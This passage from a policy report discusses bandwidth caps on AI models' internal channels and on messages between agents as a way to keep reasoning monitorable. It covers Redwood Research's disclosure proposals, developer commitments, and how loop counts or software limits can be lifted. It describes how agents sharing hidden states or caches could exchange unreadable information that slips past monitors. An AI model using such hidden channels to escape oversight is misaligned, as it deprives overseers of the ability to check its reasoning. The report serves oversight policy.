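Later methods keep calculating while updates are in transit. In simulations, *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) found that the bandwidth this requires can fall as models grow, because each training step takes longer and leaves more time to send the updates. On very slow links, however, the original DiLoCo keeps processors busy only 36% of the time at 100 megabits per second and 53% at 200, according to *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026). Overlapping five steps of calculation with communication adds at most one percentage point at those speeds, though the paper's own methods do considerably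 better. A link of 100 megabits per second is 32,000 times slower than the H800's, although it connects whole groups of machines instead of neighbouring chips.

Suppose a government had capped communication between groups of machines at one hundredth of what ordinary training used in 2022. That would have seemed strict, but DiLoCo would have needed only a fifth of the allowance. A cap between AI components can fail in the same way, as the 21-bit comparison of million-bit strings shows. If a cap is based on the best current method, it stops working once someone finds a method that needs less communication. A cap below a proved minimum avoids this problem, as long as the system satisfies the proof's assumptions.

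The chip rule is an imperfect test of the proposal because it limited the speed of communication, not the total number of bits. Chips with slow links can still exchange the same data if they take longer. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a model like theirs could generate at most 67 tokens per second over network links of 50 gigabytes per second, and about 1,200 over links of 900 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek's success shows that skilled engineers can adapt to a limit on speed, but it doesn't show that a cap on bits per step would fail.

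### What developers have said

Developers have made few public commitments about their models' internal channels, and those concern reasoning that people cannot read, not bandwidth. The *Issue Brief* (January 2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers, "all else equal", prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, until researchers can learn as much from a model's internal states. It also suggests that a developer might turn down a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. But it adds that other considerations may override its recommendations, so a developer could adopt a wider channel without breaking any promise.

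After the dispute over GPT-6 Astra, Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 paper on monitorability and is now a researcher at OpenAI, called for leading developers to jointly commit to never training a large recurrent model. OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned. The card does not specify the limit, so outsiders cannot tell when OpenAI has reached it.

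Some people at OpenAI question whether such limits are worth defending. Joshua Achiam argues that readable reasoning was always too fragile to be a long-term basis for safety, and that coordinating everyone around it is a mistake. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replies that a safeguard's eventual failure is no reason to break it early when nothing can replace it. A proven bandwidth cap would be less fragile in this respect, because more capable weights could not get around it. That advantage is still theoretical, because no such proofs exist for large models.

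### What outsiders could check

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report the opaque serial depth of all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. The request covers prototypes that only the company uses, so outsiders would learn about a worrying design before its release, when it is easier for the company to abandon.

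A company could disclose depth without revealing its architecture. It could report, for example, that its deepest model is 1.8 times as deep as a named open model, with both measured by the same published method. Outside evaluators could check this without seeing the design by interviewing employees. Employees could also tell the evaluators directly if the figure was false. This would protect trade secrets, but the check would depend on employees' honesty and knowledge.

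Redwood Research also wants companies to publish a policy explaining which architectures they consider risky, what test results would show that a model with a risky architecture is still easy to monitor, and how they weigh performance against monitoring. Companies would ideally disclose roughly how much of their research computing and staff goes to risky architectures. Outside experts would review the evidence about every six months, and possibly also whenever a new design greatly increases depth. They would see the full test results and could run their own experiments.

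Depth alone would not reveal all communication between agents, because agents that share parts of their caches can exchange a great deal of unreadable information with little increase in depth. Redwood Research therefore asks companies to say whether agents communicate in hidden states, share memories stored that way, or receive parts of each other's caches. Counting the bits transferred would add to these answers. For Gemma 3 1B, sharing the cache entries for 100 tokens would transfer about 21 million bits, while 100 written tokens carry 1,800.

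An evaluator with access to the design could check most of a bandwidth cap before training, because the vocabulary, the size of each message, the number of rounds and the rules for sharing caches are all in the code or the planned settings. But the evaluator could not yet check whether the company will keep those settings, or which facts will reach each component when the system is in use.

### Limits that are easy to lift

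The number of loops in a looped transformer is one such setting. Going from two loops to eight takes about four times as much computation in the looped layers, but no new weights. If the model works well with the extra loops, a company under pressure from a competitor could make the change in a day. Doubling the depth of ordinary models has taken developers years. The benefit of extra loops may be limited, though, as Huginn's results on some tests suggest.

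A guarantee has to be based on the greatest depth at which the model could readily run and perform well. Redwood Research suggests that this figure is informative, but considers the greatest depth used in practice the most important one to track.

A cap on channel width can be harder to remove if it is part of the weights, because a model that has learned to read only written tokens has no matrices for reading a hidden state instead. But a developer can still widen the channel without retraining from scratch. Wang and colleagues added latent feedback late in training, and Huginn can use it with no extra training. A width limit set only in software, such as a maximum number of tokens per message, is as easy to change as a loop count. An evaluator would therefore have to inspect the running system again after its release.

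### One safeguard among several

Even without a proof that it prevents agents from planning something harmful, a cap can make other safeguards work better by limiting what a monitor has to examine. If two agents can exchange at most 10,000 bits, they can send about 400 words of ordinary English at 18 bits per token. A person can read that in two minutes, and a monitoring model can check every message. The Frontier Model Forum similarly recommends monitoring written reasoning as one of several layers of defence, because monitoring misses harms that need no complex reasoning.

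Competition is the main reason to doubt that developers would keep a stricter cap. If latent feedback saves training computation, a company that refuses to use it pays more for the same performance or sells a weaker model. Customers may then move to competitors' systems, which the company's cap does not limit. A careful developer could lose revenue and influence over industry standards without making the most dangerous models safer.

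Public information could reduce this pressure. Jakub Pachocki said he revealed Astra's approximate depth to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Companies that can verify each other's limits have less reason to widen their own channels for fear that others already have. But if wider channels make models cheaper or better, companies would still have an incentive to widen them, so strict caps inside models would probably need a shared rule that outsiders can enforce. Limits on messages between agents are easier for one company to adopt alone, because it can keep using text and give up only the gains from switching to hidden states.
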